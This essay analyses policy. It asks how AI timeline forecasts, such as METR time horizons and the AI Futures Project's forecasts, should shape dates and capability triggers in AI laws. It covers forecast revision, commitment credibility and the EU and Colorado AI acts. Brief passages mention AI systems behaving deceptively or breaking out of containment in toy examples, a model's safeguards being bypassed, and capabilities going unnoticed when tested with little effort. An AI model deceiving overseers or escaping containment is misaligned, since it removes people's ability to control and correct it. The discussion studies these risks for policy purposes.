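A government might extrapolate from a measured trend instead of relying on opinion. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times from the same measurements, depending only on the starting year: 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

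Suppose a legislature wants a safeguard in place before AI can do a month's work alone, or about 167 hours. The longest horizon METR had reported by May 2026 was "at least 16 hours", for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March. Reaching 167 hours from 16 takes log₂(167/16) = 3.38 doublings, which is 301 days at the fastest rate, 443 at the middle one and 663 at the slowest. Counting from March 2026, the law would need to take effect around the start of 2027, the middle of 2027 or the start of 2028. The deadline can therefore move by about a year depending on the starting year chosen for the trend line.

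The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, because METR considers its tasks too short to measure anything longer reliably. If the true figure was 32 hours, every date would come one doubling time earlier, or three to six months. A 20 percent error in the starting horizon would change the dates by only one to two months.

The choice of tasks matters more than either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. The researcher who made the estimate had expected about four times. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' work, horizons seem to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about 320 hours on the easily checked tasks and perhaps six hours on ordinary company work.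 A capability trigger set at 167 hours would already have fired on the first set of tasks and be far from firing on the second. This weakens the idea that capability triggers avoid the problem of forecasting. They do not need a predicted date, but they depend on a measurement that varies more than the forecasts do.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks ordinary work matters most. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites internal OpenAI and Google data showing AI handling far shorter tasks than the popular charts imply. The length of tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

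The AI Futures Project also brought its dates forward that autumn. Its main new evidence was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Naam hardly uses data from Anthropic, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The two sides were therefore looking largely at different companies and different quantities, one at the length of tasks completed and the other at the speed of research. Both could be right about what they measured, but anyone writing a law would still have to choose between them.

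Other measures do no better. In August 2026, AI Futures Project set out a simple method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a present speedup of 2, meaning that programmers work twice as fast, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. An automated coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. But Kokotajlo also mentions 1.04 as a rough lower bound for the present speedup, based on an earlier METR study. Starting from 1.04 takes nearly nine doublings and gives a date in 2030. This two-year gap comes from disagreement about how much AI speeds up programmers today, not about how fast the speedup will grow.

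### How much should a sound forecast move?

Forecasters ought to revise when they learn something, even though people often take frequent revisions as a sign that they don't know what they are doing. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin have shown how much revision to expect from anyone who updates probabilities correctly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence.

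Take a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a given system will exist by 2030. If the forecast is p, its uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50 percent and zero when the answer is known. Augenblick and Rabin's result is that

expected sum of squared revisions = p(1 − p) − expected value of q(1 − q),

where p is the first forecast and q is the last. The right-hand side is the uncertainty that the forecaster expects to remove. If the answer becomes known, the last term is zero and the sum is p(1 − p), which is the most it can be.

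The result holds because a sound forecaster cannot predict the direction of the next revision. A forecaster who expects to raise the forecast next month should raise it today. Revisions are therefore uncorrelated, so their average squares add up to the average squared difference between the first and last forecasts. For example, suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance and then learns in one step whether it happens. The forecast rises by 0.9 one time in ten and falls by 0.1 nine times in ten. The average squared revision is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, which equals 0.1 × 0.9.

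A forecast can move a lot even when the forecaster is updating correctly. Suppose a forecaster starts at 30 percent, updates every quarter and will know the answer in four years. The squared revisions should add up to 0.21 on average, or about 0.013 for each of the 16 updates, which corresponds to a typical revision of about 11 percentage points. A change from 30 to 40 percent between one spring and the following summer would be quite normal.

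Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent in November 2026, after a run of scientific results that included a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The square of that revision is 0.0225, less than a tenth of the 0.25 that someone starting at 50 percent should expect their squared revisions to total by the time the question is settled.

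The same rule works for dates if variance replaces p(1 − p) and the forecast is the mean year. A forecaster whose uncertainty about the year has a standard deviation of ten years should expect the squares of their revisions to add up to as much as 100, enough for one revision of ten years or 25 of two years. Most AGI forecasts are at least this uncertain, so changes of a year or two are small. Published series usually give medians, for which the rule is only approximate.

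The limit applies on average, so one surprising sequence doesn't prove that a forecaster is unsound. Uncertainty also doesn't have to fall with every update. A forecast that goes from 10 to 30 percent becomes more uncertain, since p(1 − p) rises from 0.09 to 0.21. A reader asked AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should narrow the range of dates for an automated coder. The project replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up". The range could still widen, particularly if the evidence pointed to later dates.

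Properly checking forecasters against this rule takes many questions with known answers, and AGI will provide at most one. Still, under the rule, repeated revisions in the same direction are more suspicious than large ones. The researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier in three successive surveys, though different people answered each time and three revisions are a small sample. In Todd's comparison, too, nearly all the forecasts that were wrong about AI abilities predicted progress that was too slow. He says his own early forecasts often fell halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and the faster one continued. If other forecasters did the same, the misses share one cause and are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

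The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint more bluntly in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026). He thinks many of the people who shortened their forecasts that month were catching up on evidence they should have used earlier.

### Revisions that carry no information

Augenblick and Rabin's rule applies to revisions made in response to evidence. Some published revisions have other causes, and a legislature that moved its dates because of them would be reacting to noise.

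One reason forecasts change is how analysts process survey answers. AI Impacts first reported 2059 as the result of its 2022 survey, but later work gives 2060, so the change that followed is sometimes reported as 12 years and sometimes as 13. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher supplies only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts must use judgement both to fit a curve to each set and to combine the curves.

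An individual's forecasts can also change when nothing about AI has changed. A commenter on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a discussion of the April revision, first placed their own forecasts between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. They withdrew this after looking more closely at the numbers, and remarked that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

The April revision had several causes. METR's tests of new models provided new evidence that horizons were continuing their fast trend. The forecasters had also switched to METR's new set of tasks and reanalysed the old data. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months, of the total shift of about a year and a half. A reader who saw only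 the new date could not tell how much each cause contributed.

The definitions behind forecasts also change. Before August 2026, the group's documentation implied that its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, but some of its forecasters assumed that the dates did not. The group then decided that all its forecasts would assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The dates are now clearer, but their meaning differs slightly from that of the earlier ones.

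Readers also see changes that the forecasters never made. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes substantial errors in press reports that the group had postponed its predictions. *AI 2027*'s authors never all thought that the events it describes were more likely than not to happen by 2027. By the time they were writing it, Kokotajlo's median had already moved past that year, and 2027 had come to illustrate how things might go if progress was fast.

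The November revision is harder to classify. The forecasters estimated from METR's report that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4 percent. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, but Lifland and colleagues conclude that their model was probably wrong. The evidence is also weak in places, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and its figure for the share due to AI was a guess. The forecasters were responding to real news, but another revision of similar size in the opposite direction would not be surprising.

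### Do unstable forecasts rule out dates?

This record is a good argument against one kind of rule, a restriction that takes effect in a single predicted year and is hard to postpone or bring forward, because the forecast behind the date will probably have changed by the time it arrives. A deadline based on the month-long task, for example, was uncertain by a year even before anyone's opinions were considered.

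The argument that changing forecasts weaken the case for fixed commitments is too broad. A stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate. The researchers' date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, which could have reassured a legislature just before the date moved by 12 years. Many dates in law also have little to do with AI forecasts. A deadline for hiring auditors, for example, depends mainly on how long it takes to hire them.

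Small forecast revisions also matter less than they seem to, because the two triggers cost almost the same near the probability at which the date trigger became the better choice in the worked example. A government that chose the capability trigger at 30 percent and kept it when the forecast rose to 40 percent would lose about 1, a tenth of the cost of the safeguard. If the forecast rose to 80 percent, it would lose about 10. A government therefore has little reason to reopen a law with every quarterly update, but it has good reason to do so after a change like the one in November 2026, if it believes the new forecast.

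The date usually should not be the forecast's median either. In the same example, the safeguard was worth adopting once the chance of danger passed 25 percent. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for an AI at least as good as top experts had a median of 2030 but gave a 28 percent chance that it would arrive during the presidential term ending in January 2029. A legislature that accepted those numbers would want the safeguard before 2030, and earlier still if the harm were ten times larger. The early end of a forecast can stay where it is while the median moves by years. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast had a median of 2047 but also gave a 10 percent chance by 2027.

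### Planning for a wide range

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should hold broad forecasts, which spread the probability over decades, rather than short or long ones, because too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Forecasters are also less certain than they appear from their headline numbers. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then, and his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median is 2038, with a range from three years to a hundred.

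Ord thinks officials are liable to make two mistakes with an uncertain forecast. One is to pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty clears, which Ord expects to happen only when the events are already under way and most of the useful responses are no longer available.

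He recommends that governments hedge against early arrival, when they would be least prepared, without giving up on slow projects. He estimates about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that needs five years to pay off keeps about 80 percent of its value. He adds that if AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, the core technology and the balance of power may all be different. This is a problem for detailed rules of any kind, because a threshold based on how companies train models today could be useless by then, even if the forecast behind it was correct.

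Forethought published the essay mainly for people planning careers and research, and Ord does not say what a law should contain. His argument supports safeguards that would be worth having under most timelines. It is less useful for judging expensive restrictions, which are worthwhile under some timelines and wasteful under others. Mowshowitz expects AI to advance much faster but reaches a similar position. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

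Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AI forecasts as scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They want governments to have contingency plans in case advanced AI arrives early, and to identify concrete signs that would make them reconsider. Their examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

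Sarma and colleagues are wary of letting such signs start a policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, and policy did not change much in response to any of these events. The researchers take this partly as evidence that thresholds are hard to specify beforehand and that people dispute their meaning once AI crosses them. But no law required anyone to respond, so policy might equally have changed little because nobody had committed to act. Reconsidering also takes time, which matters little for workforce policy but a great deal if the danger comes a few months after the sign.

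Ord also reports an argument from Helen Toner's essay on how "long" timelines have become "crazy short": the disagreement about dates matters much less than it used to. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years and thought preparation should begin at once because it would take so long. People with long timelines saw no sign that advanced AI would arrive within 30 years. Many of these sceptics now expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, the same range that people with short timelines used to give.

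Toner's point is persuasive for anything that takes a decade to build, such as expertise in government or a science of testing AI systems. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 has nearly as much reason to start on these now as someone who expects it in 2030. The point is much less persuasive for restrictions. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expects remote work to be fully automated in 2045. If he is right, a costly limit that began in 2027 would be in force for 18 years before the automation it was meant to address. Toner's point also doesn't cover everyone, since the median forecast among LEAP experts is still 2050.

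### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, an AI forecast can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry adopted Moore's law as a target, and firms invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to. Predictions that AGI is near can similarly speed up its development by attracting money and talent, but they can also prompt governments to slow it down.

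The AI Futures Project's November forecast could turn out wrong because people acted on it. It gives 2027 as the likely date for a superhuman AI researcher if nobody slows development, and the project calls for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If governments or companies followed this advice, that system would not arrive in 2027. People who remembered only the date would count the forecast as a failure, even though the delay was what the project had wanted.

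It is hard to judge a law that limits AI training by whether its forecast came true, because the limits may affect the outcome. Suppose a legislature limits training from 2027 because it expects dangerous systems in 2028, and none appear that year. Opponents will say the law was based on a false alarm, and supporters will say it worked. The absence of dangerous systems in 2028 isn't enough to show which side is right.

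Forecasts that state their conditions help somewhat. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the expected dates would change under different policies, which would also help a government judge whether a proposed limit is likely to achieve anything. A legislature could record two forecasts when it passed the law, one with the limits and one without. Later evidence could then count against the first, but assessing the second would remain partly a matter of inference, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the law.

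## Why bind in advance instead of deciding when the time comes?

A government that distrusts AI forecasts could make no commitments and decide what to do once dangerous systems appear. Economists have an objection that applies even if the government is well informed and well meaning when it decides.

### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that policymakers who always choose the best action for the moment can get worse results than those who follow a rule. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. If people do build there, the government's best response is to protect them with expensive dams. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. If people knew that the government would never build any, they would live elsewhere. Economists call this time inconsistency because the best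 plan at the outset is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out.

In simplified form, let x be what people do first, π what the government does afterwards, and S the result for society. A government with discretion takes x as given and chooses π so that ∂S/∂π = 0. But x depends on what people expect π to be, so the best plan satisfies

∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dπ) = 0.

The second term is the effect of the expected policy on earlier behaviour. A government that decides at the last minute ignores this effect. The argument does not assume that policymakers are, in Kydland and Prescott's words, "stupid or evil".

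A rule in this sense can set out different responses to different events, as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains. Capability triggers are rules of this kind.

A developer may sincerely plan to stop at a threshold until its safeguards are ready. By the time it gets there, it has signed up customers and borrowed money for data centres, and a rival is a few months behind. Stopping would now hurt it more than it expected, so it carries on. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause. But not every change of plan is time inconsistency. If the rival's progress is a real surprise, the developer has new information, and continuing may be right. The debts are a case of time inconsistency if investors lent the money because they never expected the developer to stop.

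A government can face the same problem. Suppose that continuing past the threshold without safeguards causes expected harm of 12. Preparing safeguards early costs the developer 2 and allows a short stop that costs 1. Without preparation, the stop is long and costs 15. If the government has discretion and the developer is unprepared, the government lets it continue, because the expected harm of 12 is less than the 15 a stop would cost. The developer foresees this and bears little of the harm, so it does not prepare, and society loses 12. If the government has to enforce the stop, the developer prepares, and the total cost is 3.

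Preparation can fail, for instance because the threshold arrives earlier than anyone forecast. A bound government must then impose the long stop, for a total cost of 17. If this happens with probability q, binding costs 3 + 14q on average, which is less than 12 if q is below about 64 percent. The advantage disappears if nobody yet knows how to build the safeguard, because a developer then can't prepare it even under threat.

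Binding rules can even benefit the companies they bind. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for customers. Both can work on safety, and they share revenue that rises with the product's total safety. For illustration, suppose each unit of safety adds 2 to revenue, which they split equally, and s units of safety work cost a company s². Without a law, each company does only half a unit, because half the revenue from its work goes to the other, and each makes a profit of 0.75. If the law requires one unit from the first company and two in the finished product, the second company must also do one unit. Each then makes a profit of 1, and the product is twice as safe.

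A weak rule applied at the wrong stage does harm. If the law requires only that the finished product have 0.8 units of safety, the first company can do no safety work and leave the second to reach the minimum. The first company's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.8, while safety falls from 1 to 0.8. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety, which is plausible for reliability but much less so for protection against catastrophes that mostly hurt other people.

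### What makes a promise credible?

The developer in the example prepares only if it believes the government will enforce the stop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or would leave one worse off. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through.

In a 2023 brief on AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described four ways to make a promise harder to break or fake. "Tying hands" means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, before an audience that will punish a breach. Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example on testing facilities. Installment costs are paid later, for example on continuing checks of how data centres use their chips. Reducible costs are also paid at the start, for example on AI models that are easier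 to interpret, but whoever makes the promise can offset them over time through its own behaviour.

An if-then commitment mostly works by limiting what a developer can do later. It costs little until a model reaches the threshold, so a developer that doesn't intend to keep it can sign as easily as one that does. Spending money up front is more convincing, because a developer that has already built secure storage for its models has less to gain from breaking a promise to use it. But it also makes a mistaken commitment more expensive, because the money can't be recovered.

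Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why tying hands may fail when AI becomes very powerful. They discuss how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival, so their argument applies to developers only by analogy. Tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking a promise exceeds the gain from breaking it, and that gain grows with the power of the AI. If AI makes the economy grow very fast, a financial penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial by the time it is due. Leaders can also change their minds or be replaced by people with different intentions.

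For a company, this means that the threat of damage to its reputation may be enough to make it keep a promise about modest models, but not one about models worth far more than its reputation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies may sincerely intend to put safety first, but can't credibly promise it without outside enforcement because shareholders press them to cut corners. Outside enforcement can also end when the government changes. President Biden's reporting rules for powerful models ended after a change of president, although a statute would have been harder to remove.

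### Slow legislatures and fast executives

Another argument for binding in advance is that legislatures are slow. During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, the AI policy publication Transformer warned that legislation might take another 24 months after an AI model crossed a tripwire. If time horizons double every four months, they would double six times in that period, a 64-fold increase.

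In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei also argued from speed and gave up a position he had held for several years. Until then, Anthropic had favoured measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, controls on chip exports and better data on AI's effects on jobs. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the exact form of the risks and the best way to test for them were unclear, so a detailed law might have missed the worst ones. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary framework. Amodei warned that requirements that mattered little could take up 95 percent of the work of complying with a fixed list, while some of the biggest risks weren't on it. A law is much harder to change than a company's own framework.

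Amodei said the evidence had changed. Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the most advanced models posed real risks to cybersecurity, and he thought biological risks might soon follow. He now wanted mandatory third-party testing for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block a model that failed, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. By November he was also proposing limits on training.

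Amodei still accepted the idea of option value. He thought the information he had been waiting for had arrived, but he wanted to keep waiting before legislating against more extreme dangers. His essay is an example of deciding when the time comes, and it shows the drawback, since he thought policy was already at least a year behind. A conditional law passed in 2024 could have been in force when Mythos Preview appeared, but his experience with fixed lists is a reason to doubt that it would have required the right things.

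A government that decides late can still act quickly, because a president can act without new legislation. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the US government suspended an Anthropic model on 12 June 2026, three days after its public release. The government cited a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. The model was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block misuse.

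This was far quicker than Congress, but developers and customers could not have predicted it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's new approach volatile and ad hoc. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* reports widespread uncertainty in the cybersecurity market, where defenders had hoped to use the restricted models to protect American networks. The episode weakens the argument from speed, at least for a government that already has the power to act, but it strengthens the argument from time inconsistency, because developers can't prepare for an unwritten rule.

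### Agreement between people who disagree

People who disagree about the danger can still sign the same if-then commitment. It settles who acts and how "without needing to predict when", in the words of *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026).

In the earlier worked example, a safeguard costs 10 and prevents harm of 40. Suppose a worried legislator puts the chance of danger at 60 percent and a sceptic puts it at 5 percent. The expected cost of having no rule is 24 by the legislator's estimate and 2 by the sceptic's, compared with 10 for adopting the safeguard now, so they disagree about adopting it. With a perfect test and an instant response, a capability trigger has an expected cost of 6 by the legislator's estimate and 0.5 by the sceptic's, so both prefer it to adopting the safeguard now or having no rule.

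But in that example the test made errors and the response came late, so the trigger costs about 15.6 by the first estimate and 3.1 by the second. The worried legislator would now prefer the safeguard at once, and the sceptic would prefer no rule. The compromise works only if both sides trust the test.

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, expected some people on both sides to reject the compromise. He conceded that testers will probably never rule out a dangerous capability completely, so people who think the risk is huge and imminent may find any such scheme too lax. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh an innovation's benefits and drawbacks in advance. A sceptic might also sign because they expect the trigger never to fire, then dispute the result if it does. Making the agreement early achieves little if the parties can reopen it at that point.

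### Thresholds that passed without action

Sarma and colleagues oppose automatic triggers partly because AI has passed many milestones without much change in policy. They take this as a sign that thresholds are hard to specify and easy to dispute. They add that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

One of their examples is MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent, compared with about 90 percent for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, but researchers found that it could guess a missing answer option 57 percent of the time, which suggested it might have seen test questions during training. A trigger set just below the experts' score would have fired without showing that the model had an expert's abilities.

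*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online post, draws the opposite lesson from such milestones. It imagines a pledge people might have made in 2020 to pause if AI behaved deceptively, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. AI has since done or nearly done all of these things, so the post argues that companies should act as if they had made the pledge and pause until safety researchers at least agree on what safeguards are needed and the companies have put them in place. One reader thought this might help with the "boiling frog" problem, in which people accept a large change because it comes in small steps.

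The milestones are weak evidence for either view. Nobody had promised to respond to them, and passing a professional examination doesn't make an AI system dangerous. The post's imagined pledge is weak evidence too, because its author chose the milestones after the events. Companies now sell AI agents as ordinary products, and many people would regard a pause at the first signs of agency as a false alarm. The pledge also names no safeguard that would end the pause. If anything, it supports the objection that thresholds are hard to specify.

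Real commitments are better evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models released in April 2026. OpenAI had set a threshold for cyber capabilities, judged that GPT-5.5 met it, and introduced safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5, but it activated no protocol under Anthropic's safety framework because the framework had no cyber threshold.

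This is weak evidence that commitments make a difference. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the leading laboratories were already limiting access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, so there was some response even without a threshold. OpenAI could also release its model without breaking its commitment, so this case didn't test time inconsistency, which is a problem when keeping a promise means giving up something valuable.

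Experience also supports the objection that people will dispute whether a model has reached a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers reported early warnings or could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. A policy can settle such disputes by requiring the safeguard unless the developer rules the capability out, but this causes more false alarms. More false alarms are acceptable if the safeguard is better security, but might not be if it is a long halt. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to demonstrated capabilities, so their objection is strongest against triggers that use general measures of progress.

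### What binding costs

A bound government gives up the chance to respond to what it learns. Kydland and Prescott accepted this for economic policy and suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having Congress pass rules that take effect only after two years. Such a delay makes a rule credible, but in AI it would leave a mistaken threshold in force for the same six doublings that make slow legislation a problem. Their case for rules doesn't depend on how well policymakers understand the effects of their actions. But choosing a good rule still requires predicting how it will work, so a government can bind itself to a bad one.

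Karnofsky suggests that voluntary commitments include an "escape clause", which lets a developer stop complying if a rival that hasn't made the same commitment is close to building a more capable model. This protects a careful company from losing to a reckless one. But competition from such a rival is also the most likely reason a developer would break its commitment, so the clause makes the commitment much less credible.

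Binding also gives developers a reason to manipulate results near the threshold. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking to get a higher score. Under a capability trigger, a developer may instead want a low score, and might get one without cheating. Karnofsky points out that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it with different prompts, further training or extra tools, so a company that tests its own models can miss an ability by trying less hard to find it.

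Finally, a rule can last because someone profits from it. When Amodei published his June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The incentive is real, though the prediction isn't evidence that Anthropic had this motive. A developer that has already paid for testing and security gains an advantage if new rivals have to pay for them too, and auditors benefit if the law requires developers to hire them. Both would have reason to defend a threshold even after it stopped separating dangerous models from harmless ones. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to replace a measure as well as change its value, but companies that would profit from a weaker rule could use the same procedure to lobby for one.

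## What has happened to the dates and thresholds in AI laws?

Since 2023, the European Union and several American governments have put dates and compute thresholds into binding AI rules. The EU and Colorado have postponed their main dates, and Colorado replaced its law before it took effect. Lawmakers have changed the compute thresholds much less, even though developers now get more capability from the same amount of training compute.

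### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Most apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by their use rather than their capability. Some of these systems stand alone, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and others are built into products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Providers must, among other things, manage risks, document their systems, keep records and make human oversight possible.

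These duties have date triggers and were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those built into products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can change these dates, and the Commission must first propose the change.

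The Omnibus explains the delay in its recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law. Companies were supposed to rely on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. The standards and the Commission's guidance were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. According to the recitals, keeping the original date would have raised costs too much to be justified.

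The postponement also has a lasting effect. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of it. The later date therefore extends this exemption to stand-alone systems that reach the market during the extra 16 months. This may not matter much for software that developers redesign often, but a hiring tool that stays the same could remain exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

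When legislators reopened the law to change its dates, they also changed its content. They weakened a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, and moved most machinery from the Act's direct scope into separate rules. But they also added a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament's list of amendments to the Commission's draft, adds a ban on systems that generate such non-consensual images.

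### Why the EU chose fixed dates

In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties start once the tools for complying with them were ready, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The legislators then dropped the readiness condition and made those two dates the fixed start dates.

Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that before a published standard could start the duties, the Commission would have had to decide that adequate measures existed to support compliance. Duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after that decision, according to Baker Botts' *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*. A decision on 1 October 2026, for example, would have started them on 1 April 2027, eight months before the date now in force. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have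 made no difference, because the backstop would have come first.

In March 2026 the Council accepted the delay but replaced the conditional start with fixed dates, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Members of the European Parliament also wanted a fixed timetable, which Pinsent Masons says was to give businesses a clearer timeline. The fixed date gave companies 16 months' notice, whereas a Commission decision could have come at any time and left them six months to comply, which would have made it hard to plan hiring, testing and product launches.

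If the aim was to protect the public as early as possible, the Commission's version was at least as good. Its latest dates were the same, and the duties could have begun sooner if the standards were ready before June 2027, which was far from certain. The Omnibus gives the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, three months before the duties begin for stand-alone systems.

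A conditional start could also have given companies that wanted a later start a reason to slow down work on the European standards, which industry experts help to write. The backstop would have limited the delay. Fixed dates remove this incentive only if companies believe the dates will hold, and the EU has now moved them once because the standards were late.

The legislators also had to finish before August. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the original duties would otherwise have taken effect, probably before the standards and guidance existed. With a date trigger, the old rule applies if legislators fail to agree, which put pressure on those who wanted to change it.

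### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024 to prevent AI systems from discriminating when they help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required companies to take reasonable care and carry out annual impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Legislators couldn't agree on changes in the regular 2025 session. In a special session that year, they agreed only to postpone the effective date to the end of June 2026.

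A working group of legislators and officials then negotiated a replacement. Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) in May 2026, about six weeks before the original law would have taken effect. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

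The replacement is narrower and drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Developers must instead document the uses and limits of their systems for the companies that buy them. Those companies must tell people when they use such a system in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain what part the system played. That person can ask to correct false information and to have a human reconsider the decision, so far as this is commercially reasonable. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law removes many important safety and testing requirements.

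Colorado has also repeated part of the EU's mistake by giving its attorney general until 1 January 2027, the day the main duties begin, to adopt rules explaining them. Companies may therefore have no time to study the final rules before they have to follow them. The state set aside $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take less than half of one employee's time. Late guidance should matter less until 2030, because the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was deliberate or repeated.

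Only a new act of the legislature can change the start date of Colorado's AI law, but the attorney general can clarify which systems the law covers. It applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, and the attorney general may publish examples and objective indicators of material influence.

### What caused the delays?

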